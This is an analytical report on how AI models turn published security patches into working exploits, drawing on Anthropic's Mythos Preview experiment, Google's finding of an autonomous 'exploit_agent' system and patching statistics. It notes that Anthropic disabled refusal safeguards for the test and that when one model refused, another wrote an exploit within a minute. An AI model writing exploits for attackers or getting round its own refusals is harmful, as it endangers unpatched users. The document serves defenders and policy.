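Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse this kind of work, and nobody was defending the test machines. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, without the full browser's further barriers between that engine and the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. So neither set of exploits would take over a remote computer without other steps. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

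The headline counts come from three attempts at each patch, and the times are those of the fastest success. An attacker would have to work on all the patches in parallel to match these figures. The Windows times also exclude about two hours of preparing the files. To check how consistent the models were, the researchers ran 50 attempts at a proof of concept for each Firefox patch. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 patches, so for those at least, the number of attempts hardly matters. Opus 4.8 succeeded every time on only one.

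Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any computer received the patch through Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating fleets of machines. They report that a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers and that a forced restart comes on day 11, but neither figure shows when the first computers receive the patch. In a gradual rollout, some receive it well before day seven, perhaps within hours. The figures support only the weaker claim that exploits could be ready while many computers still lacked the patch and more than a week before the forced restart.

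They also say that one person can now turn a month's worth of patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. But in the experiment, Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows patches, and the eight successes cost $15,700. At that rate, a few thousand dollars would pay for about two exploits, which may still be enough because an attacker often needs only one.

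Defenders could also pay $2,000 to learn that a patch is urgent, and Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that software makers use automatically generated exploits to decide which bugs to fix first. But defenders then have to install the patch, while the attacker already has a working exploit.

### An attacker's system that reads patches

Google found an attacker doing something similar a few months later. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers' growing use of systems in which several AI agents work with little supervision. One of the cases was the first Google had seen of attackers turning patches into exploits with no human involved, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's previous report, two months earlier, had found no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

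Google discovered a system named exploit_agent on a server that outsiders could reach. It used several AI models, some from leading companies and some that the operator hosted. When the makers of popular web applications announced patches, the system compared the code before and after the patch, wrote an exploit for the likely flaw and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The system's settings included a comment the operator had written in Russian.

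This is good evidence that at least one attacker has automated the whole sequence, but little evidence of how well the system works. Google has not published how long it took to turn a patch into an exploit. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from break-ins that didn't involve patches.

Google expects n-days to be a more efficient use of AI for attackers than zero-days, because a patch limits how much material a model has to study. This fits Anthropic's results and suggests that a scan of released software can give attackers easy leads even if they never search for new flaws.

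In a case from August, attackers had been combining two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, as zero-days. Within a day of the disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, another company, GreyNoise, observed a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organizations. The attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models too. In one network, they went from a first foothold to full administrator rights within minutes.

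Attackers were already using the PaperCut flaws before anyone disclosed them, so keeping quiet would not have protected users. But as Rescorla's model assumes, disclosure brought in more attackers, who could start from public information rather than discover the flaws themselves, as the first group had to.

Attackers are also using AI for some of the other steps that Anthropic's experiment left out. Riley reports that one attacker used a publicly available system of AI agents during a break-in in the American aerospace sector, and that another spent more than a month scanning organizations in Asia. For now, these systems leave a lot of evidence behind, which Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes as a trade of stealth for speed. Defenders who watch their networks can use that evidence to spot an attack, but an attack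 that takes only minutes may have succeeded by then.

### When a rumor is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, publicly proposed a fix for a library that OCaml programs use to communicate over the web. The flaw could let a visitor reach files that a website was not supposed to share. Attempts to exploit that kind of flaw reached Madhavapeddy's own website within about ten minutes, according to Willison (2026). He would normally have expected discussion of a fix to take a few days, and thought a release within a week or two reasonable.

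Madhavapeddy concluded that somebody was using software to monitor public code for fixes. The timing could also be a coincidence, because automated scanners try this common type of attack on websites all the time. The patch-reading system that Google later found makes Madhavapeddy's explanation more plausible, but one burst of traffic isn't enough to confirm it.

In his other, more convincing test, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agents to find the flaw from a rough description, without showing them the fix. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote an exploit in under a minute, according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter. One model's refusal therefore offers little protection if another model complies. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's realization that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available".

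This was one simple flaw, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer when he wrote the description, so it may have been a better hint than a real rumor would be. The result is still unsurprising, because a description makes the search much easier, as it does in the CyberGym test.

### What this means for embargoes

An embargo is the period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure. It gives developers time to write a fix and lets the companies that ship the code prepare their updates together. Small leaks during an embargo used to do fairly little harm. An outsider who heard that something was wrong with a library's handling of file names still had to find the mistake, and often lacked the skill or patience. An AI agent can do that search cheaply, so leaking the general subject may now be almost as bad as leaking the details.

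Long embargoes are the most vulnerable because they leave more time for a hint to leak or for someone else to find the flaw. Willison (2026) gives the planned schedule for a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it with the help of AI on August 19. Within two days they had confirmed that an attacker could use it to run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, without logging in. They reported it on August 24. PHP's security team acknowledged the report four weeks later, and the schedule called for patched versions on October 21, 58 days after the report.

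Suppose a usable hint has a 5% chance of reaching an attacker each week. The chance that one does is about 34% over an eight-week embargo and about 10% over two weeks. Nobody has measured the real weekly risk, and it must vary with how many people know about the bug. But if AI makes smaller hints usable, the risk rises and the best embargo length gets shorter.

If PHP had shortened the embargo and published its fix after two weeks, web hosting companies would have had less time to prepare, and attackers could have studied the fix while those companies were still testing it. The people who most need an embargo are also the slowest to update. The vulnerability may leak during a longer embargo, but publishing the patch certainly gives attackers information about it.

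The same problem affects early warnings that name only the product, such as those in Project Zero's trial. An attacker learns very little from the name of a large product such as Windows, but the name of a small library with one obvious place where outside data comes in might be a useful hint.

### Hiding the fix

Developers have tried several ways to make a fix less informative. Brumley and colleagues considered disguising it by changing a lot of other code at the same time. They thought this would easily defeat their own system but might not stop a better one, and that the extra changes could slow the program down. Ressler advises against disguising fixes, and Chrome's developers no longer do it. Some projects take the milder precaution of holding back the test that goes with a fix, because it can show how to trigger the flaw. Anthropic's experiment incidentally tested this precaution,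 since Mythos Preview did not have those tests, and it still made proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 Firefox patches.

Another idea from 2008 was to encrypt the patch. The maker would send out the encrypted patch, wait until most machines had it, and then publish a short key that unlocked it everywhere at once. This would stop early recipients from attacking people who had not yet downloaded the patch. But machines that were offline would miss the key, and everyone would have to wait for protection, even if a few attackers were already using the flaw. It also would not protect people who have the update but put off restarting. Open-source projects would have to keep the source code of the fix private too, or attackers could read it there.

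Keeping the fix private until the release would have removed the 19-day head start in the Firefox experiment. Madhavapeddy proposes private development, among other measures, according to a reader's summary under Schneier's post. But fewer people can review a private fix, which matters if 7% of security fixes are incomplete. Private fixes also make more work for maintainers. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood considered putting the fixes straight into the public code because keeping a dozen of them separate until the next release had become too much trouble.

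The same flood of reports has delayed the public catalog. Willison reports that GitHub used to assign rclone's CVE numbers in two or three days, but by August it was taking three to four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore had to publish some fixes before they had CVE numbers. A company that relies on the catalog to find out what to update may hear about a flaw weeks late, while an attacker who watches the code can start on an exploit as soon as the fix is published.

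Some companies now hide all their source code. Cal.com, which makes a calendar tool with nearly 1,000 contributors, closed its code in 2026 because of the risk from AI, according to Corbridge's *Update #47*. Closing the source hides fixes if the software runs only on its maker's computers. If customers install the software, the Windows results suggest that closing the source mostly makes the attacker's work a bit harder. The company also loses outsiders who might have found and reported flaws, and attackers can keep copies of the old code.

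### Releasing fixes faster

Open-source projects can also shorten the time that a public fix waits for a release. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes arrive at random times and go out with the next update, the average wait falls from about 15 days to three and a half. An attacker who needs 12 hours to write an exploit could use it against every user for an average of about 14 and a half days on the monthly schedule, but only about three on the weekly one. Faster releases therefore help a great deal even when the exploit comes before the update. Users still have to install the update once it is out.

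About 5% of the older open-source security fixes introduced new errors, and developers who ship a fix within days have less time to notice such errors. Users who have had bad experiences with updates may then wait longer to install the next one.

Large batches offer some protection by giving attackers more to sort through. Microsoft fixed about 972 flaws in its September 2026 update, a record at the time, according to Schneier. In Anthropic's Windows test, exploit attempts cost about $750 per patch, including failures, so trying all 972 would cost roughly $730,000. But an attacker doesn't have to try them all, because Microsoft's notices give the type and severity of each flaw, which is enough to pick out a few dozen promising ones.

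Madhavapeddy also proposes virtual patching, in which a service between a website and its visitors blocks requests that look like an attack. The site gets some protection before its owner installs the fix. This suits web software, where one company may filter traffic for many sites, but it can't help with a flaw in a desktop program or a kernel. A filter may also miss a variation of the attack.

### Leaving no patch to study

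All these measures are meant to shorten the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it. Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of bugs would be more durable, for instance by moving important components to memory-safe languages. Catching a flaw before release has the same advantage. If Mozilla had found the 18 Firefox flaws before shipping the code that contained them, the public fixes would have looked the same, and Mythos Preview could presumably have built the same eight exploits. But the exploits would have worked only on early test versions, which few people use. Mozilla also wouldn't have needed an embargo, so it could have discussed the flaws openly and published its tests for them.

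A fix to unreleased code can help attackers find a flaw in released code if both contain the same mistake. Attackers can start from a recent change and search for related flaws, as Google's Big Sleep did in SQLite. When a review catches a mistake in new code, developers therefore have good reason to check the released product for the same mistake before they publish the fix.

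## How soon attacks follow disclosure, and how soon users install fixes

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview took between one and 12 hours to build each of its eight exploits. The harm this speed can do depends on how quickly attackers were already moving and how many machines have the fix when an exploit appears. Security companies publish figures on both, but these are easy to misread because the companies start counting from different events and look at different sets of flaws.

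### How long attackers take

Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, calculates the average time from patch to first known attack for flaws that attackers have used. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the first known attack then came before the patch on average, by one day in 2024 and an estimated seven days in 2025.

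VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which the company first found evidence of attacks in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the flaw's CVE was published, another 9% within the next month and 26% during the rest of the first year. The remaining 36% had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the share attacked by publication day fell to 23% in the first half of 2026, while the median time from publication to attack dropped from 120 days to 80.

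Rapid7, another security company, reported much faster exploitation for the third quarter of 2026. It found that exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and that 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

| Company and period | Counts from | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Patch | Flaws attackers used, including zero-days | Average of −7 days |
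| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CVE publication | 495 flaws of any age with first evidence of attack | Median of 80 days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Public disclosure | 43 newly exploited serious flaws | Average of 3 days |

A median of 80 days and an average of three days can both be right. VulnCheck includes a ten-year-old flaw if attackers have only just started using it. Rapid7 must have left such flaws out, because a single flaw first attacked after a year would add more than eight days to an average across 43 flaws. A count of recent flaws also misses attacks that haven't happened yet, which makes attackers look faster than they are. For example, a flaw disclosed in August but first attacked the following March won't appear in the third-quarter figures. The sample is also small. If the 71% refers to those 43 flaws, it describes about 30 of them.

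### What a negative average means

Zero-days push Mandiant's average below zero because they are the only flaws that can be attacked before a patch exists. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts 97 zero-days and 41 n-days among the 138 exploited flaws from 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the average's fall to five days partly to the larger share of zero-days and partly to attackers exploiting n-days sooner.

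The average alone doesn't show which of those two causes changed it. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in one year, five of them 22 days before the patch and five 28 days after it, for an average of +3 days. The next year they exploit seven before the patch and three after it, with the same timing. The average falls to −7 days, although attackers have become no faster at exploiting patched flaws.

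Now suppose that in the third year attackers use ten more flaws, each two days after its patch, because AI has made patches easy to turn into exploits. The average rises from −7 to −2.5 days. Users are worse off, but the average seems to have improved. We can therefore learn very little about patch diffing from Mandiant's −7 days, and a less negative average for 2026 wouldn't be good news if n-day attacks caused the change.

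A few extreme cases can also move the average a long way. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before its disclosure. In a group of ten flaws, that one case would lower the average by 18 days. Many of the dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that companies often don't publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter.

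The n-days on their own would be a better guide to how fast attackers exploit flaws after a patch is released. Attackers first exploited 39 of the 41 n-days in 2023 within six months of the patch, CPO Magazine reports.

VulnCheck warns that its share of flaws attacked on or before the day their CVE is published isn't a count of zero-days either. Some fixes, such as rclone's, come out before the CVE. If an attacker learns of a flaw from such a fix and exploits it before the CVE is published, VulnCheck still includes it in that share.

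### Most flaws see no known attack

All these times are for flaws that attackers have used, which are a very small share of those disclosed. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Qualys found that 357 of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 (0.7%) could be exploited remotely, had a working proof of concept and were being used by attackers. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the 2025 share at 0.8%.

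A headline figure that 71% of exploitation starts within a week covers only the flaws that attackers eventually use, not all new flaws. Suppose software makers disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers eventually use 1% of them, or ten. If 71% of those attacks start within a week, attackers will have used about seven of the 1,000 flaws by then, so the chance for a typical flaw is about 0.7%. The chance that a particular company is among the early victims is lower still.

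These shares are minimums, because some attacks go unnoticed. They may also be low mainly because there are few skilled attackers, rather than because few flaws are useful to them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that human labor limits the number of attacks, not a shortage of vulnerable targets. They cite RAND's study of zero-day exploits, which found that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks. An attacker who has to spend three weeks on each flaw will pick only the most valuable ones, but many more become worth exploiting if the work takes 12 hours.

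Murphy and Stone expect the change to be worst for what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Many of these have avoided attacks so far because attackers had better uses for their time. That protection disappears if AI makes each extra attack take little effort. The argument is plausible, but if it is right, the share of flaws that are exploited, or at least the number, should rise once attackers have good models.

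### The rise in 2026

The number of exploited flaws has started to rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared disclosures and attacks during the first eight months of 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in that period, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

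Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month, up from 11, an increase of two thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, a figure that may compare the same months of each year.

Some of the growth in disclosures comes from changes in reporting rather than better bug-finding. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that organizations that issue CVEs have been clearing backlogs and that more projects now publish advisories through GitHub. Reporting changes explain the growth in attacks less easily, although better monitoring can reveal attacks that would previously have been missed.

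Google attributes the rise in exploitation to n-days rather than "a flood of new zero-days", and VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. In the first half of 2026, attackers first used about 116 flaws on or before the day of publication, down from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. The number they first used after publication rose by about a fifth, from an average of 314 per half-year to 379.

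One would expect this pattern if AI were helping attackers exploit patches and disclosures more than it helped them discover flaws. Google's analysts suggest this explanation only as a possibility. The totals can't show which attackers used AI. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter, but a report on a break-in won't usually reveal how the attacker wrote the exploit.

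Google and VulnCheck disagree about how much has changed. VulnCheck found that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Their findings may differ partly because Google's data include July and August, after attackers had gained access to better models. The two companies also count different sets of flaws. For 2025, Google counted 127 exploited flaws, while CISA added 245 to its catalog and VulnCheck added 884 to its own. VulnCheck includes flaws from any year and many in WordPress plugins, which are website add-ons, so its count could barely register a rise in attacks on major business software that would be obvious in Google's.

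In one of Google's cases, attackers used a flaw that AI had found for defenders. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI discovered the flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups had started within a week. The disclosure almost certainly helped most of them, because six groups are unlikely to have discovered the flaw independently in the same week. Nobody can say whether any of them would have found it without the disclosure.

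### Whether AI-discovered flaws attract more attacks

Google's analysis found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, in *Google*), which should make them attractive to attackers. But Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, which he compares with VulnCheck's 1.4% for all flaws. He concludes that the data don't suggest AI-discovered flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

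The comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that attackers first used in the half-year, including flaws published long ago, divided by the number published in the half-year. The AI-discovered flaws were mostly new, so attackers had had little time to use them, and it would be fairer to compare them with other new flaws. VulnCheck's ratio implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published in those six months, and the roughly 200 that attackers used within 31 days are about 0.6% of that number. By that measure, attackers used AI-discovered flaws about twice as often as other new flaws.

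That comparison also has problems. Some AI-discovered flaws had been public for more than 31 days, and researchers may have used their AI on popular software, which attackers also prefer. With only 14 cases, chance alone could have moved the rate up or down by half. No good evidence yet shows that AI-discovered flaws are safer or more dangerous than others. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the main AI bug-finding programs started in April and May, so the period covers only their first few months.

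The ratio for all flaws fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later, according to Garrity and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). As with the Glasswing firms, disclosures grew faster than attacks, with new CVEs up 45% and newly exploited flaws up 10% in the latest half-year. Companies therefore have more patches to sort through to find the ones that matter.

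### How long users take

Verizon's annual breach report covers attacks from November 2024 to October 2025, before the AI models of 2026. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the incidents, more often than through stolen passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

Organizations were already getting slower at fixing flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median time to patch one rose from 32 days to 43, and the number that a typical organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, so the median can't be the time it takes to fix a typical flaw on every machine.

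Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion patching records from over 10,000 organizations. Each record covers one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, but the share of flaws still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. As with software makers' backlogs, the nine-day median excludes flaws not yet fixed, and the number of records had grown by 78% in a year.

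The type of system matters more than the year. Qualys examined 52 flaws for which it had a full history of attacks and fixes.

| Type of system | Time to install a fix |
|---|---|
| Windows computers on Microsoft's managed update service | 90% of machines within 7 days |
| Staff computers in Qualys' data | Median under 14 days |
| Network edge devices in Verizon's 2025 report | Median of 32 days, but only 54% of flaws fully fixed within the year |
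| Servers running Oracle's WebLogic, one flaw | Median of 125 days |
| Cisco network equipment, one flaw | Median of 232 days |
| Devices whose maker has stopped issuing fixes | Never |

The figures for edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that employees use to connect from home, come from ASIS International (2025). Attackers can reach these devices directly from the internet, and had used most of the edge-device flaws in Qualys' sample before disclosure. Updating an edge device can disconnect a whole office. Companies often install server patches only during scheduled maintenance because those updates can also interrupt service.

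Browsers that update themselves should be among the fastest software to get fixes, but they are hard to measure remotely. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues note that network scanners are poorly suited to studying flaws in browsers and document readers, so they used five years of data from 8.4 million computers. Embedded devices such as cameras and home routers are probably among the slowest to get fixes, even when their makers still issue them, because the owner often has to know that an update exists and install it by hand.

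Qualys' customers pay to track flaws in their software, so they may well install fixes faster than average. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

### Comparing attackers with defenders

Qualys found that for 88% of the 52 flaws it studied, the average organization took longer to install the fix than attackers took to start using the flaw. Attackers had used 26 of the flaws before disclosure and used another three on the day of disclosure, so in many cases faster patching could not have put defenders ahead. Defenders were slower than attackers on about 17 of the other 23. For example, attackers first used a WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, but organizations took 242 days on average to fix it.

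Even in those 17 cases, attackers didn't necessarily break into most organizations. The attackers' time is measured to the first known attack on anyone, whereas the defenders' time is an average over everyone. If the first attack, on day 10, hit a single embassy, a company that patches on day 50 may still have patched in time. Qualys also chose flaws with well-documented attacks, and those flaws are probably more serious than most.

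Counting machine-days (the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable) better shows what faster patching could achieve. Qualys did this for Follina, a Microsoft flaw that attackers could exploit through a Word document. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines.

| Period | Machine-days of exposure |
|---|---|
| 30 days of attacks before disclosure | About 12,000 |
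| First 23 days after disclosure | About 6,200 |
| Rest of the year | About 14,600 |

Patching every machine on the day of disclosure would have avoided about 63% of this exposure, and finding the flaw before Microsoft released the code would have prevented it entirely.

### If an exploit arrives after 30 days, five days or 12 hours

Qualys' patching records allow an estimate of how many machines lack a fix when an exploit arrives. In the latest yearly data, 86% of flaws were still open when CISA added them to its catalog, 68% a week later, 35% after 28 days, 21% after 91 days and 9% after a year. The figures below assume a straight line between those points.

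The table compares this with two other curves. One is Lohn and Jackson's formula, which assumes that half of machines have an available fix after 100 days. The other describes a well-managed group of Windows computers, 90% of which are patched after a week, assuming that the same fraction of the unpatched machines installs the patch each day.

| Exploit arrives after | Qualys' customers | Lohn and Jackson's formula | Well-managed Windows computers |
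|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35% exposed | 81% exposed | Almost none |
| 5 days | 73% exposed | 97% exposed | 19% exposed |
| 12 hours | 85% exposed | Over 99% exposed | 85% exposed |

Thirty days is close to the average time to exploit that Mandiant reported for 2021–22, five days is its average for 2023, and 12 hours is how long the slowest of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits took. When exploits took a month, a company that patched promptly was almost completely protected against attackers who worked from the patch. When an exploit takes 12 hours, even the fast group has 85% of its machines exposed when attacks can begin.

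The percentages for Qualys' customers count from when CISA lists a flaw, which it does only after attacks have begun. By then, 14% of the flaws had already been fixed. If the count began when the patch was released, 100% would be unfixed at the start. Companies also hurry more to fix flaws in CISA's catalog, so ordinary patches probably take longer to be installed.

How quickly users patch after an exploit arrives matters as much as the percentage of machines still unpatched when it arrives. On Qualys' curve, an exploit that arrives after 30 days leaves the average machine exposed for about 53 days during the first year. If the exploit arrives after 12 hours, the average rises to about 69 days, an increase of less than a third. Machines that go unpatched for months account for most of the exposure in both cases, and they were already exposed when exploits took longer to arrive.

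For well-managed computers, average exposure rises from almost nothing to about two and a half days. That is still far less than 69 days, but it is a larger change than slow organizations see. Fast exploits therefore do the most harm to people who patch promptly, because they used to be safe from n-days. Slow organizations were already easy targets, and the greater danger for them is probably that AI lets attackers reach more of them.

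All of this applies only to flaws that attackers choose to exploit. A 12-hour exploit is a rare emergency if that remains about 1% of flaws, but companies will face the situation in the table's bottom row much more often if AI makes it easy to turn every promising patch into an exploit.

### Faster releases and faster installation

Software makers have responded by releasing fixes sooner. Chrome's two-week cycle cuts the average wait from two weeks to one for fixes that have to wait for a new version. Firefox's weekly updates cut the average wait by about 11 days. For a person who restarts the browser every day, these faster releases remove most of the delay. Saving 11 days would make little difference for the Cisco equipment, where the median wait for installation alone was 232 days.

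Governments are also pushing for faster installation. A 2026 CISA directive recommends installing some patches within three days, for instance when attackers are already using the flaw and can automate the attack. On Qualys' curve, about 78% of known-exploited flaws are still open three days after CISA lists them, so very few organizations are close to meeting this timeline across all their systems.

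Companies have reasons to wait before installing a fix. About 5% of the older open-source security fixes introduced new errors, while attackers use only about 0.7% of flaws within a week of disclosure, by the earlier estimate. For a typical flaw, a company that waits a few days to see whether the patch causes trouble for others is more likely to avoid an error than to suffer an attack. But a break-in usually does more damage than a faulty update, and an attack is much more likely when a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a machine without a password. Such flaws made up 34 of the 43 in Rapid7's sample, counting all those that needed neither a login nor any action by a user.

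Hurried patching can also cause serious outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages in the same week, November 11 to 17. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, and the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. The director's statement is one official's account of one outage, so it doesn't show how often fast patching goes wrong, though it does show that even an agency with the NSA's expertise can break its own systems this way.

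A company can lower that risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and extending it to the rest if nothing fails. But if an exploit takes 12 hours to appear, a two-day trial leaves nearly all the machines exposed for a day and a half. Companies could shorten the trial for the few patches that fix the most dangerous flaws, but they have to identify those flaws before the attacks start. Some already do. Qualys' customers fixed 63.7 million records before CISA listed the flaws in them, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of records grew faster, so the share fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%.

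For servers and network equipment that can't go offline at short notice, Qualys recommends blocking suspicious traffic or isolating the machine until the next maintenance period. A company can put these measures in place within hours and reverse them more easily than a faulty update. But they don't fix the flaw, so the machine is exposed again if somebody removes the restriction before installing the patch.
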